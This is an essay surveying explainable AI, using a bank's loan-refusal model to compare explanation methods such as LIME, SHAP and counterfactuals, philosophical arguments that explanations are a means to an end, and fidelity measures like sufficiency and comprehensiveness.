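# Should explainable AI be judged by the decisions, actions and understanding it enables?

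## Explanations of AI systems and the ways to judge them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is AI research that tries to show people how and why AI systems produce their outputs. The need for it grew with machine learning. Early AI systems reasoned in logical steps over symbols that a person could more or less read, so a record of the steps could serve as an explanation. Machine-learning models build their own internal representations from data. They work far better, but often nobody can say why a particular input led to a particular output. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that launched the US defence research agency's XAI programme, describes the problem as partly a result of AI's success.

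In explainable AI, an explanation is information about how or why a model produced an output, in a form its recipient can use. Researchers usually score explanations by how accurately or fully they describe the model. In a growing body of work, researchers instead propose judging explanations by what they let people do.

### One model, four recipients

Suppose a bank trains a neural network on hundreds of items from credit reports to predict whether applicants will repay. The model recommends refusing one applicant, and four people want an explanation.

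The loan officer has to decide whether to follow the recommendation, so she needs reasons to trust or doubt it for this applicant. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), an IBM paper, suggests showing her similar applicants who received the same decision. The demonstration in *AI Explainability 360* (2021), a paper on IBM's software for explaining models, also shows whether the similar applicants repaid their loans.

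The refused applicant wants to know what counted against him and what would change the answer. An example explanation in *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021) advises a refused customer to raise the average age of his accounts from 73 months to 80, adds that two other factors must also improve, and names the time since his last credit inquiry as the one to work on first. The officer's comparison with similar cases would help him much less. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) points out that knowing an applicant's credit score resembles another person's might help an AI engineer but has little or no value for the applicant.

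The engineer needs to know whether the model has learned something silly, so she looks for patterns across many applicants more than at this one file. In practice, explanation methods serve her better than the other three people. Jessica Newman's *Explainability won't save AI*, published by Brookings, describes a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used these methods. Most of the deployments supported internal engineering work, chiefly as "sanity checks" and to catch spurious correlations, and few reached customers or other outsiders.

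The fair-lending examiner checks whether the bank obeys anti-discrimination law. The reasons for a decision about one applicant reveal little about that. She needs to know whether the model disproportionately harms people of a certain race or with some other protected characteristic (an attribute the law forbids using as a basis for a decision), and whether the bank looked for an alternative model. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, add that auditors and regulators need a record of both human and algorithmic decisions, because they may have to establish who was responsible.

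These differences appear in tests of real products. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, gave seven technology companies the same set of credit models and asked for the information lenders need for three regulatory purposes: telling applicants why they were refused, checking for discriminatory effects and managing the risk that a model fails when economic conditions change. Some tools found relevant information for each purpose, but no single tool was best for all three.

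### The main forms of explanation

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) formally defines an explanation as any function of a model's inputs and its prediction. This definition covers nearly everything researchers call an explanation. The table gives the main forms, with invented examples for the refused loan.

| Form | What the person receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
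| Feature attribution | A score for each input's contribution to one output | Card balances: −0.21. Years in current job: +0.06 |
| Counterfactual | A changed input that would produce a different output | With card balances $2,000 lower, the model would recommend approval |
| Similar cases | Past cases that resemble this one | Seven of the ten most similar borrowers defaulted |
| Surrogate model | A small, readable model that imitates the large one | A five-question decision tree that agrees with the network for 90% of applicants |
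| Internal features | A description of what parts of the network respond to | One group of units activates when an applicant has several recent credit inquiries |

Feature attribution is the most common of these in lending, and its two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many small changes to the applicant's data, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple weighted formula to the results, using the weights as the scores. SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it jointly. It treats each input as a player and scores it by the average change in the output when that input is added to the others. The forms overlap, because a LIME explanation is also a small surrogate model that holds only near one case.

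The scope of an explanation matters as much as its form. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) distinguish local explanations, which give the reasons for a specific decision such as one rejected loan, from global ones, which describe general patterns. They suggest that local explanations suit people who want a decision justified, while global ones suit scientific work and detecting bias. On that view, the applicant needs a local explanation and the examiner needs a global one, though an odd local explanation can still give the examiner a reason to look further.

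### Accurate, liked and helpful

Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour. *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly's report of a 2025 seminar of XAI researchers at Dagstuhl in Germany, says feature attributions are usually checked for fidelity by masking the inputs they rank as important and seeing whether the output changes. If it hardly changes, those inputs did not matter much to the model, despite their ranking.

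An explanation can have high fidelity even if the model it describes is faulty. Gilpin and colleagues give the example of a system that detects cancer in medical images. A saliency map, which shows feature attributions as highlights on an image, may mark the name of the hospital. If the system did rely on the name, the map accurately explains a faulty model and would be valuable to an engineer.

Completeness is how much of the model's behaviour an explanation covers. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, take up a distinction from earlier work by Kulesza and colleagues between completeness, in the sense of generality, and soundness, which is accuracy about a particular phenomenon and so lies close to fidelity. The two pull against each other. "Late payments count against applicants" may hold for most of the bank's customers and be too vague to account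 for any one refusal. A precise set of scores for one refusal may be no guide to the next. (For attribution scores the word also has a narrower, arithmetical sense, namely that the scores add up to the output difference being explained.)

An explanation's end goal is what it should enable its recipient to do: make a better decision, act effectively, understand, or detect discrimination. Newman compares statements of purpose from three communities and finds that engineers stress controlling and improving the system, while policy bodies stress protection against bias and people's agency in decisions about them. Blattner and colleagues include the end goal in their scoring as usability, meaning how well a tool picks out information that people can use for a particular task, for example to show a consumer how she could improve her chance of approval.

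An explanation can be accurate, appealing or helpful without being all three, though these properties are easily confused. A complete printout of several hundred attribution scores might be perfectly accurate but leave an applicant who was refused credit with no idea what to do. A fluent, courteous paragraph might please him while naming factors that the model ignored. Rough advice to pay down his credit cards first might get him approved next year, although it describes only a small part of the model.

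Liking is the weakest guide of the three. Gilpin and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer in which people were satisfied with "placebic" information, which had the grammatical form of an explanation but no content. They call people's standard for explanations "shockingly low" and worry about systems that become trusted without being trustworthy. People also misjudge what they have understood. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) look back on their work in DARPA's programme and report that participants formed "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems and often held on to them. For this reason, Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring perceived and actual understanding separately. A loan officer who is wrongly confident that she understands the model may follow it when she should overrule it.

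### DARPA's aims and the three kinds of test

The idea of judging explanations by their use dates from the start of the current wave of research. In August 2016, DARPA called for techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The intended users were people who depend on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst choosing which flagged items to pursue or an operator deciding whether to send an autonomous vehicle on a mission. Work began in May 2017, with eleven teams developing explainable systems and another studying the psychology of explanation.

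Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, concede that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient, but insist that the test is how explanations help human users. Their framework measures users' satisfaction, the accuracy of their mental model of the system, their task performance and whether they trust the system when they should. It gives extra credit for users' ability to correct the system's errors. The planned experiments compared people who worked with explanations, without them and with deliberately incomplete ones, and included a control group using a conventional system that offered none. Comparing the same system with and without explanations matters most because it separates the effect of the explanations from that of the AI's recommendations.

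Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper appeared as that programme was starting. They complained that interpretability research relied on a sense of "you'll know it when you see it", and they divided evaluation into three kinds.

Application-grounded evaluation uses real people doing the real task. For the bank, loan officers would decide actual applications with and without explanations, and researchers would compare the quality of their decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard success in such an experiment as strong evidence because the experiment tests the objective directly. They also want a demanding baseline, which is how much human-written explanations help other people with the same task. However, experts' time is expensive and the experiments are hard to design well.

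Human-grounded evaluation uses real people but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. Researchers might ask participants which of two explanations is better, have them predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or ask what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Choosing between explanations mostly measures preference, while predicting an output tests understanding. Neither shows that an explanation would help a loan officer make better lending decisions.

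In functionally-grounded evaluation, a researcher computes a formal property that stands in for an explanation's quality, such as how few inputs it mentions, without testing the explanation on people. This is quick and inexpensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of model or the property, and they list the choice of stand-ins as an open problem. To address it, they proposed a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and performance on the task in each cell. Researchers could then look for what the successful combinations have in common. One suggested entry was a collection of loan-discrimination cases in which the system's output would have to help a lawyer.

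Much of the field continued without that validation. Stumpf and colleagues report that many XAI studies involve no human participants. They also include early results from a review by Timo Speith, who found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating XAI systems across 160 publications. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) is more critical. It describes researchers pursuing incompatible goals under the same name, and argues that most current systems fail to support the sense-making that users' trust depends on.

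### What the dispute is about

Is the worth of an explanation entirely a matter of how far it advances a particular recipient towards a particular end goal? There are three serious answers.

Use could be the only standard for judging explanations. Guo and colleagues come closest to this view, as they value explanations insofar as they improve a decision-maker's expected performance. Use could also be one standard among several. Blattner and colleagues treat transparency as "a means to an end", but they score fidelity, consistency (whether different tools identify the same drivers of a model's behaviour) and usability separately, so a tool can do well on one and badly on another. Or use could be the standard for any explanation that first meets a minimum of fidelity. Stumpf and colleagues recommend this order for testing, saying that researchers should make sure an explanation is mathematically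 sound before they run user studies on it.

The answers agree about most explanations but disagree about hard cases. Suppose the bank gives every refused applicant the same advice about card balances, and many of them later qualify for loans as a result, although the model refused some of them for quite different reasons. If use is the only standard and later approval is the goal, the advice is a good explanation even for those people. If an explanation must also meet a minimum standard of fidelity to the model, the advice fails for them, however many later get loans. Someone who applies several standards has to weigh the benefit against the inaccuracy.

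Judging explanations by their use also requires someone to choose the user and the goal. A soothing letter that reduces complaints serves the bank but may do nothing for the applicant. Goals can also be hard to define. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations precisely when they cannot fully specify what they want from a system, and give a "fair" loan model as one example. If they are right, success will be hardest to measure in some of the cases where explanations matter most.

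For the examiner, the standards partly merge. Stumpf and colleagues treat the joint performance of human and AI as irrelevant to auditing, and count fidelity, stability, coverage and the auditor's actual understanding among the most important measures. An explanation that misdescribes the model could lead her to clear a discriminatory lender or accuse an innocent one. She needs fidelity to achieve her goal, so someone who believes that only use matters can accept that need without adding a second standard. The loan officer and the applicant might need much less fidelity.

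## The argument that an explanation is a means to an end

The loan officer, the refused applicant and the examiner want explanations for different purposes. Some philosophers conclude that an explanation of an AI system is worth having because of what it leads to, and that researchers should choose and judge it accordingly. Their arguments fit together like this:

1. People want explanations of AI systems in order to achieve something further, such as catching discrimination or contesting a decision.
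2. Apart from those goals, "explainable" and "interpretable" have no settled meaning that a researcher could measure.
3. Different recipients and goals call for different information.
4. Someone with a goal should adopt the methods that further it.
5. So nobody can tell whether a method of explanation is suitable without knowing what it should explain, to whom and why.
6. An explanation has no value beyond its contribution to such goals.
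7. So researchers should score explanations only by how far they advance their recipients' end goals.

The sixth step is much more controversial than the first five, and the conclusion does not follow without it.

### Goals first, methods second

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, disputes the widespread belief that machine learning has a "black box problem". She argues that "interpretable" and similar words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a particular technical feature makes an algorithm interpretable. She also argues that people often want an explanation for some further purpose, such as justifying belief in an output or protecting people from discrimination. An explanation is one way to achieve that purpose. People who make explanation the aim treat "one possible solution as the problem itself" and may overlook better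 tools. For instance, a bank worried about discrimination could compare its approval rates for different racial groups without knowing how the model works internally.

In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) examines the alternatives to explanation that Krishnan proposes for achieving three common goals. He accepts that they are useful but doubts that they are enough.

| Goal | Krishnan's substitute | What the substitute leaves open |
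|---|---|---|
| Justified belief in a model's outputs | Evidence that the model is reliable | Whether it has handled this particular unusual case sensibly |
| Preventing discrimination | Fairness measures, synthetic datasets and checks of the training data | Whether these will catch every problem in practice |
| Settling a disagreement between a model and a person | Finding out which inputs each relies on | Which of them weighed the same inputs better |

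The last row matters to the loan officer. If she and the model both use an applicant's income and debts but reach opposite conclusions, she can't tell from a list of inputs which of them is right. If she disagreed with a colleague, she would ask for reasons. Krishnan herself accepts that interpretability may be useful in science, where researchers want causal explanations, and in settings where the public might otherwise reject a system.

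Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, takes a rule for choosing methods from means-end epistemology, a branch of the theory of knowledge that judges methods of inquiry by whether they further the inquirer's goals. The rule is that a person with a given goal ought to adopt certain means if and only if they further that goal. In explainable AI, the means are instruments such as LIME, and the task is to find instruments that produce explanations of topic *t* for stakeholder *s* to achieve goal *g*.

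The topic needs its own place in this formula because one person can ask about several things. An applicant with no expertise who asks why the bank refused her has no use for a detailed account of the network's internal processes. If she is also interested in machine learning, she might want that account too, and would then need two explanations.

Buchholz also allows chains of goals. An explanation can help the applicant understand the refusal, which helps her spot an error and then contest the decision. A developer chooses a method by working backwards from the last goal. A method that suits one chain can fail in another. In Buchholz's example, a counterfactual tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that she would have got the loan with £45,000. This may help her identify and contest a bad decision, but it is a much weaker guide to what she should do next because it doesn't account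 for how changes in her life would cause other changes. Buchholz concludes that developers should not use it for that purpose. He similarly criticises the EU's data protection regulation and its draft AI Act for requiring transparency without specifying what people should come to know, so that nobody can work out which methods would comply.

Buchholz's rule sorts methods into suitable and unsuitable ones but does not measure how much better one suitable method is than another. When the goal is to make better decisions, Guo and colleagues use decision theory to measure that difference.

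### The pragmatic theory of explanation

The idea that an explanation answers a particular question for a particular person is older than explainable AI. It is central to the pragmatic theory of explanation, and Bas van Fraassen gave the best-known version of that theory in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He analysed a why-question into three parts: the fact in question, a contrast class of alternatives to it, and a relevance relation, which determines what kind of reason would count as an answer.

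"Why did the bank refuse this applicant?" might mean "Why did it refuse him rather than approve him?" or "Why did it refuse him rather than his brother, who earns the same?" His high card balances could answer the first question, but not the second if his brother's balances are just as high. The applicant may also want a different kind of reason, one that justifies the bank in considering card balances at all.

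Buijsman illustrates the contrast with a story from the philosopher Peter Lipton, whose three-year-old son said he had thrown his food on the floor because he was full. That explained why the boy had not eaten it, but Lipton wanted to know why he had not left it on his plate. Buijsman complains that current explanation methods give people no way to choose the contrast. SHAP, for example, usually compares an applicant with an average across other applicants, which may not be the comparison the applicant has in mind.

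Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, applies this way of thinking to AI. He argues that the purpose of explaining a model is to make it understandable to the people it concerns, so researchers need to say what understanding a model means before their goal is well defined. He accepts that an aid to understanding may be inaccurate in some respects. A subway map, for example, distorts distances and the position of tunnels to make the network easier to follow, but it has to show the right lines, stations and intersections.

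Nyrup and Robinson's *Explanatory Pragmatism* (2022) develops a context-sensitive framework of this kind for medical AI. The PHG Foundation (2023), a British health-policy think tank, draws on explanatory pragmatism to criticise mass disclosure that ignores the audience as a form of transparency.

This argument does not imply that every helpful answer is a good explanation. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, notes that philosophers disagree about the role of context. Van Fraassen and others think context partly determines what counts as an explanation, while David Lewis thinks it affects only how well an audience understands one. If Lewis is right, a researcher can check whether a statement explains a model's output before asking whom it would help.

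Even on van Fraassen's view, the person asking chooses only the question. Once the applicant has asked why the bank refused him and not his brother, facts about the model and the two applications determine the answer. In James Woodward's causal theory, which Buijsman offers to XAI researchers as inspiration, the question likewise determines which changes are of interest, but the explanation must be true, or approximately true.

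### From serving ends to scoring by ends

People value many things, such as friendship, both for their effects and for themselves. So explanations may have some other value besides serving further goals. Krishnan comes close to denying that they do. In a passage that Buchholz quotes, she calls interpretability "a means to an end, rather than being an end in itself". However, she argues from examples and claims only that her argument holds in many cases.

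Even if explanations are always valuable only as a means to an end, that does not settle what researchers should measure. A smoke alarm is worth having only because it saves lives, but inspectors test whether it responds to smoke because they cannot wait for a fire. A lender that wants to know whether its explanations help refused applicants might have to follow those applicants for years. Testing an explanation's fidelity to the model is much quicker, and if fidelity predicts usefulness well, someone who cares only about usefulness has good reason to measure it. An explanation may also reach people with goals its designer did not foresee, and an accurate account of the model is more likely to help them than one tuned to a single task.

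Buchholz's account includes another standard besides the final goal. He insists that explainable AI always has an epistemic step at its core, in which a method explains a topic to someone, whatever else follows. The uniform advice about card balances seems to skip this step, because it got loans even for applicants whom the model had refused for other reasons, without informing them about the model. However, Buchholz uses "explanation" loosely, for anything an XAI technique produces, and does not settle how accurate an explanation has to be.

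### Whose end counts

Buchholz's rule can be applied to any goal, including a bad one. If the bank managers want fewer complaints, a soothing letter that discourages appeals counts as an excellent explanation under the rule. The PHG Foundation warns against this sort of aim, calling the pursuit of trust without trustworthiness "pernicious".

Developers often decide whose goal counts without meaning to, just by picking a method. In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) cite psychological research indicating that explainers' values influence which explanations they choose, and that this choice can strongly affect what recipients understand.

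Letting the recipient's goal prevail creates problems when an applicant wants to raise his score without becoming more likely to repay, or wants hours of personal coaching. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) decides which demands count by using contractualism, a moral theory on which a policy is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject it. The soothing letter fails this test, because applicants can reasonably object to losing the chance to correct mistakes. Fully personalised explanations also fail, she argues, because they would burden decision-makers too much. To discourage gaming, she prefers to tell people what generally causes good outcomes, such as repaying a loan, because applicants who act on that information become better borrowers.

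A researcher who measures how useful an explanation is has made a moral choice about whose goals count, and a high score is not evidence that the choice was right.

### Explanations that institutions owe people

Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanations from powerful institutions that they cannot avoid. In one of her examples, Washington, D.C. set out to improve its schools in 2009. The city introduced a model that rated teachers and used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could not find anyone to explain the dismissals. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

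These teachers lacked what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to have a say in the rules, adjust one's behaviour to them and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. There is a right to explanation only if the interest in informed self-advocacy is important, widespread and under threat, explanations would protect it better than the alternatives, and the burdens would be tolerable.

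The explanations she has in mind differ from the output of most XAI methods. In her view, decision-makers should state their rules in general terms, give the main reasons for them, and say what people usually have to do to meet the rules. Experts should help people use this information for free, much as caseworkers help people deal with welfare offices.

Vredenburgh doubts that evidence of unfairness alone could replace an explanation. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest rating, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and complained to the federal employment regulator. Vredenburgh argues that most people with the same evidence but no lawyer in the family would not have filed a complaint, because they would not know what the test was supposed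 to show or whether it showed it well.

Vredenburgh's defence of a right to explanation is openly instrumental. She argues that explanations matter because they protect an interest, and she calls false ones "instrumentally useless or harmful". She also accepts that an explanation for a refusal of benefits cannot overturn it unless there is an appeals process. But she wants to protect an ability, which a study of outcomes could easily miss. If few of the applicants a bank refuses ever appeal, explanations will hardly affect its approval figures, even though every applicant can now spot a mistake and challenge it. Taylor gives the example of an insurer that rejects a claim because of a pre-existing condition. The patient cannot change the decision, but knowing the reason lets her look for another insurer or vote for a different healthcare system.

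Legitimacy is harder to treat simply as an effect of explanations. Taylor summarises an argument by Seth Lazar that people who authorise the use of power must be able to determine whether others are using it legitimately and with proper authority. On this view, the ability to check is part of what makes power legitimate, so it matters even when nobody finds anything wrong. An explanation is still a means to that ability, and would be worthless to people who could not use it to check anything.

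Accountability may require good reasons for a decision, which no description of a model can provide. McDermid and colleagues observe that XAI methods can describe how a model reached its output but cannot justify it. A feature has a large weight because it improved accuracy in training, and people decided how to conduct the training, so people have to answer for the result. In Taylor's example, a mortgage lender's model marks an applicant down for her short loan history. The lender may use loan history because it indicates responsible borrowing, or because it correlates with wealth. The attribution score would be the same, and accurate, in both cases, but the second reason is much harder to defend.

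Respect is the best candidate for a reason to give explanations that doesn't depend on their results. Suppose a bank correctly refuses a loan to a man of ninety who will never apply for credit again. He has no error to contest and no wish to change anything. Many people would still think the bank owed him an answer if he asked why. A defender of the means-end view could reply that banks should explain every decision because they can't know in advance who will benefit, or that an answer spares the man some distress. But a kind, false letter would spare him just as much distress, and it would be disrespectful. If that is right, the bank should tell him the truth whether or not he can use it, and the explanation's fidelity matters for a reason unrelated to what he does next. However, this argument rests on an intuition about one case, and respect might require only a single true sentence.

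Critics of the right to explanation mostly judge it instrumentally, as Vredenburgh does. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, consider several versions of the right, including a right to reasons for a specific bureaucratic decision and a right to a higher-level account of a whole automated system. They conclude that each version is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or less effective than some alternative at securing what people want from it.

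Taylor argues that it may be impossible to identify which factors made the difference to a complex model's decision. When people want reasons in the full sense, she thinks asking an automated system for them is a mistake, like asking a cloud why it rained. She also argues that a right to such explanations would force banks, hospitals and governments to reveal far more than they ever had to reveal about human decision-makers. She recommends evaluating the outcomes of automated decisions instead, though she admits it is unclear how well this would serve the same goals.

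Vredenburgh can answer much of this, because she asks only for high-level rules and for the institution's reasons, not the algorithm's. Taylor replies that institutions often keep their reasons secret too, but a law can end that secrecy. The difficulty remains for models so complex that any simple account of them is misleading. Vredenburgh says that when the stakes are high and a decision distributes harms or entitlements, institutions should not use procedures that leave people unable to learn how to comply with the rules. When a decision distributes benefits, rougher explanations may be enough. She cites US credit law, which requires reasons for every refusal, as an example of treating credit as an entitlement.

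### Whether testing could replace explanation

If explanations are only a means to an end, other means might make them unnecessary. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, criticizes the principle, popular with technology companies and policymakers, that AI must be explicable. He argues that people only have to explain decisions whose potential harm calls for an explanation, and that the same should apply to machines. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players, made moves that nobody could readily explain, and this harmed no one.

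Robbins argues that an explanation of a harmful decision gives a person control over it only if she can tell acceptable considerations from unacceptable ones. But if she already knows which considerations are acceptable, programmers could write them into an ordinary rule-based program, and machine learning would be redundant. He therefore thinks banks should not use opaque machine learning to refuse loans, a decision that does require an explanation.

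Buijsman replies that people can often recognise good reasons without being able to turn them into rules. Most people can tell whether someone is driving well but could not write a program that drives. Similarly, a loan officer knows that an applicant's star sign is no reason to refuse him, but knowing this does not give her a formula for weighing his income against his debts.

The philosopher Alex London bases his case for testing on medicine. As Buijsman reports, London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and are still not certain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on plausible theories that proved false. Clinical trials are a better guide than theory, and London argues that people should likewise judge algorithms by how well they work.

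Buijsman objects that a diagnostic algorithm is more like a doctor making a decision than like a drug. A doctor who does not know how aspirin works can still explain why she prescribed it, for example because it helped patients with similar symptoms. But that reason is a record of past success, and a bank could give the same reason for relying on its model. This would be a respectable defence of the model, but the refused applicant would learn nothing from it about his own case.

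Durán and Jongsma raise the problem of a regress. If people cannot trust a model without an explanation, they seem to need a further explanation before they can trust the tool that produced the first one. Buijsman answers that the regress stops at methods whose fidelity is not in doubt, such as counterfactuals. Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by entering the changed application and seeing whether the output changes.

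How far testing can replace explanation depends on the goal. A bank deciding whether to adopt a model can learn a great deal from its record, as can an examiner checking its outcomes for unequal treatment of groups. But these tests may not reveal a mistake in an individual case. Buchholz imagines a loan applicant called Anne who believes she was rejected because her salary was too low, when the real reason was that her application contained transposed digits. An audit could show that the model is accurate and fair overall without uncovering the error that led to Anne's rejection.

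Sometimes general information is enough to expose individual errors. Vredenburgh describes an Australian government algorithm that sent people notices of welfare debts after assuming that they had earned their income evenly across the year. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people with seasonal or irregular work could correct the mistakes without an explanation of their own notices. Anne could not do the same, because the error in her case was in the figure, not the method. Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right to an explanation. How rare they are in lending depends partly on how often applicants' data are wrong.

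## Fidelity and completeness as standards

If Anne had received an explanation that wrongly cited her salary, she might have spent months looking for a better-paid job while the transposed digits stayed in her file. The basic case for fidelity is that people act on explanations, and an inaccurate one can lead them to try to fix the wrong problem.

An unfaithful explanation can mislead professionals too. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the examples of a clinician checking whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence and a developer trying to find out why a model made a mistake. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a real network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, which identified the type of X-ray machine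 and had nothing to do with the medical content. An explanation that highlighted the patient's lungs would have reassured the doctors and hidden the problem from the engineers.

Rosenfeld (2021) argues in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that a low-fidelity explanation gives regulators no basis for considering a system safe or unbiased. He also distrusts experiments that show users such explanations. If the users are satisfied or perform well, the researchers may credit the explanation because they expected it to work.

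Someone who cares only about use can accept all these examples, but the examples give a reason to check accuracy separately. The recipient usually can't see errors in an explanation, since a loan officer who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. An experiment with a few dozen loan files may also miss the unusual cases in which the explanation fails.

### Models that need no separate explanation

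Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining opaque models and use models simple enough to read. She mainly objects to surrogate models. If a surrogate matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original, so a surrogate for a true black box must be wrong for some inputs. One that agrees with the bank's network for 90% of applicants misdescribes it for the other 10%, and the loan officer doesn't know which group a given applicant belongs to.

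A surrogate may predict a model's outputs correctly but give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so a surrogate could imitate the model quite well with a rule that predicts arrest because a person is black. That rule would misdescribe the model, which does not use race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it claimed that COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool used in US courts, depended on race. She suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

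Her alternative to COMPAS has three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Long questionnaires are also more prone to mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error.

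Rudin argues that interpretable models usually don't have to be less accurate than black boxes, at least when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised items, as credit files mostly do. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and reading the models helped her team find faults in its data. She raises the possibility of banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

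Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" is too broad, because it applies only to explanations that try to reproduce the whole model. A counterfactual about one applicant can be exactly right even though it leaves out almost everything about the model. Rudin objects to counterfactuals for a different reason, which is that the smallest change on paper may not be the smallest change for a particular person. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, also reject a sharp distinction between readable and opaque models. They say that as few as ten parameters can make a model hard to analyse, and that real models often have hundreds or thousands of variables.

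Rosenfeld would measure how much better the opaque model performs than the best transparent one. In his example, a black box that detects cancer is 99.5% accurate and the best transparent model is 95.5% accurate, so users must decide whether four percentage points are worth the loss of transparency. He leaves user studies to determine how large a gap is justified for each goal.

When people can read a model, it still matters whether the model is useful. Rudin says that interpretability has no all-purpose definition, and that an interpretable model usually has a form that makes it useful to someone or fits what experts know about the subject.

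### Three measures of fidelity

When a model is too complex to read, researchers test an explanation by changing the input and seeing how the output changes. Let *s*(*x*) be the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability it gives to "refuse" for applicant *x*.

Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, applies to feature attributions. The researcher chooses a set of changes to the input, uses the attributions to predict how much each change will move the score, and compares the predictions with what the model does:

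infidelity = average of ( φ·*I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)] )²

Here φ is the list of attributions and *I* is the list of amounts subtracted from the inputs. The product φ·*I* is the sum of each amount times its attribution, which gives the predicted drop in the score. The square brackets contain the actual drop. Lower infidelity is better, and zero means the predicted drop matched the actual drop for every change tested.

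The other two measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that process text. They apply to an explanation that picks out a set *R* of inputs, such as the words that supposedly decided a case:

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R* kept)

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with *R* removed)

Sufficiency measures how much the model's score falls when the model is given only the chosen words. Despite the name, lower is better, because the score should hardly fall if those words were enough for the prediction. Comprehensiveness measures the fall when the chosen words are removed, so it should be high if they mattered.

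These tests can separate accurate explanations from ones that merely look right. DeYoung and colleagues compared two methods of finding the important words in film reviews: LIME and attention weights, which show how heavily a network weights each word. Attention weights agreed better with the passages that people had marked (0.42 against 0.28, on a scale where 1 is perfect). But removing the words that LIME ranked highly affected the model more (a comprehensiveness score of 0.19 against 0.13).

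DeYoung and colleagues say that how to measure fidelity is an open question and that the quality of a selected passage depends on its intended use. They do not claim to have found the best measures.

One weakness is that deleting parts of an input can leave something unlike the data the model was trained on. A model trained on whole reviews may react unpredictably to five isolated words, so the change in its score may reflect the oddness of the text rather than the importance of the missing words. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how a developer could exploit this. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. On a set of medical-trial reports, adding a procedure that detects altered texts raised LIME's comprehensiveness from 0.16 to 0.66 without changing the model's accuracy. It also raised the comprehensiveness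 of randomly assigned importance scores from 0.05 to 0.65.

### How accurate measures can disagree

The measures can conflict even when nobody is gaming them and the model is very simple. Suppose a model's refusal score rises by 0.6 if an applicant has a recent missed payment (A), a debt in collection (B), or both. It rises by a further 0.3 if the applicant has a short credit history (C). One applicant has all three, so his score is 0.9.

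| Factors named | Score with only these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without these | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A and C | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If the explanation may name only one factor, A ranks above C on sufficiency because the missed payment accounts for more of the score by itself. But C ranks higher on comprehensiveness. Removing the missed payment doesn't change the score, since the debt in collection still adds the full 0.6.

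Even when an explanation can name two factors, the best choice depends on the measure. A and C score best on sufficiency, while A and B score best on comprehensiveness. Naming all three gives the best possible result on both measures, but listing every input always does, however little it helps the reader.

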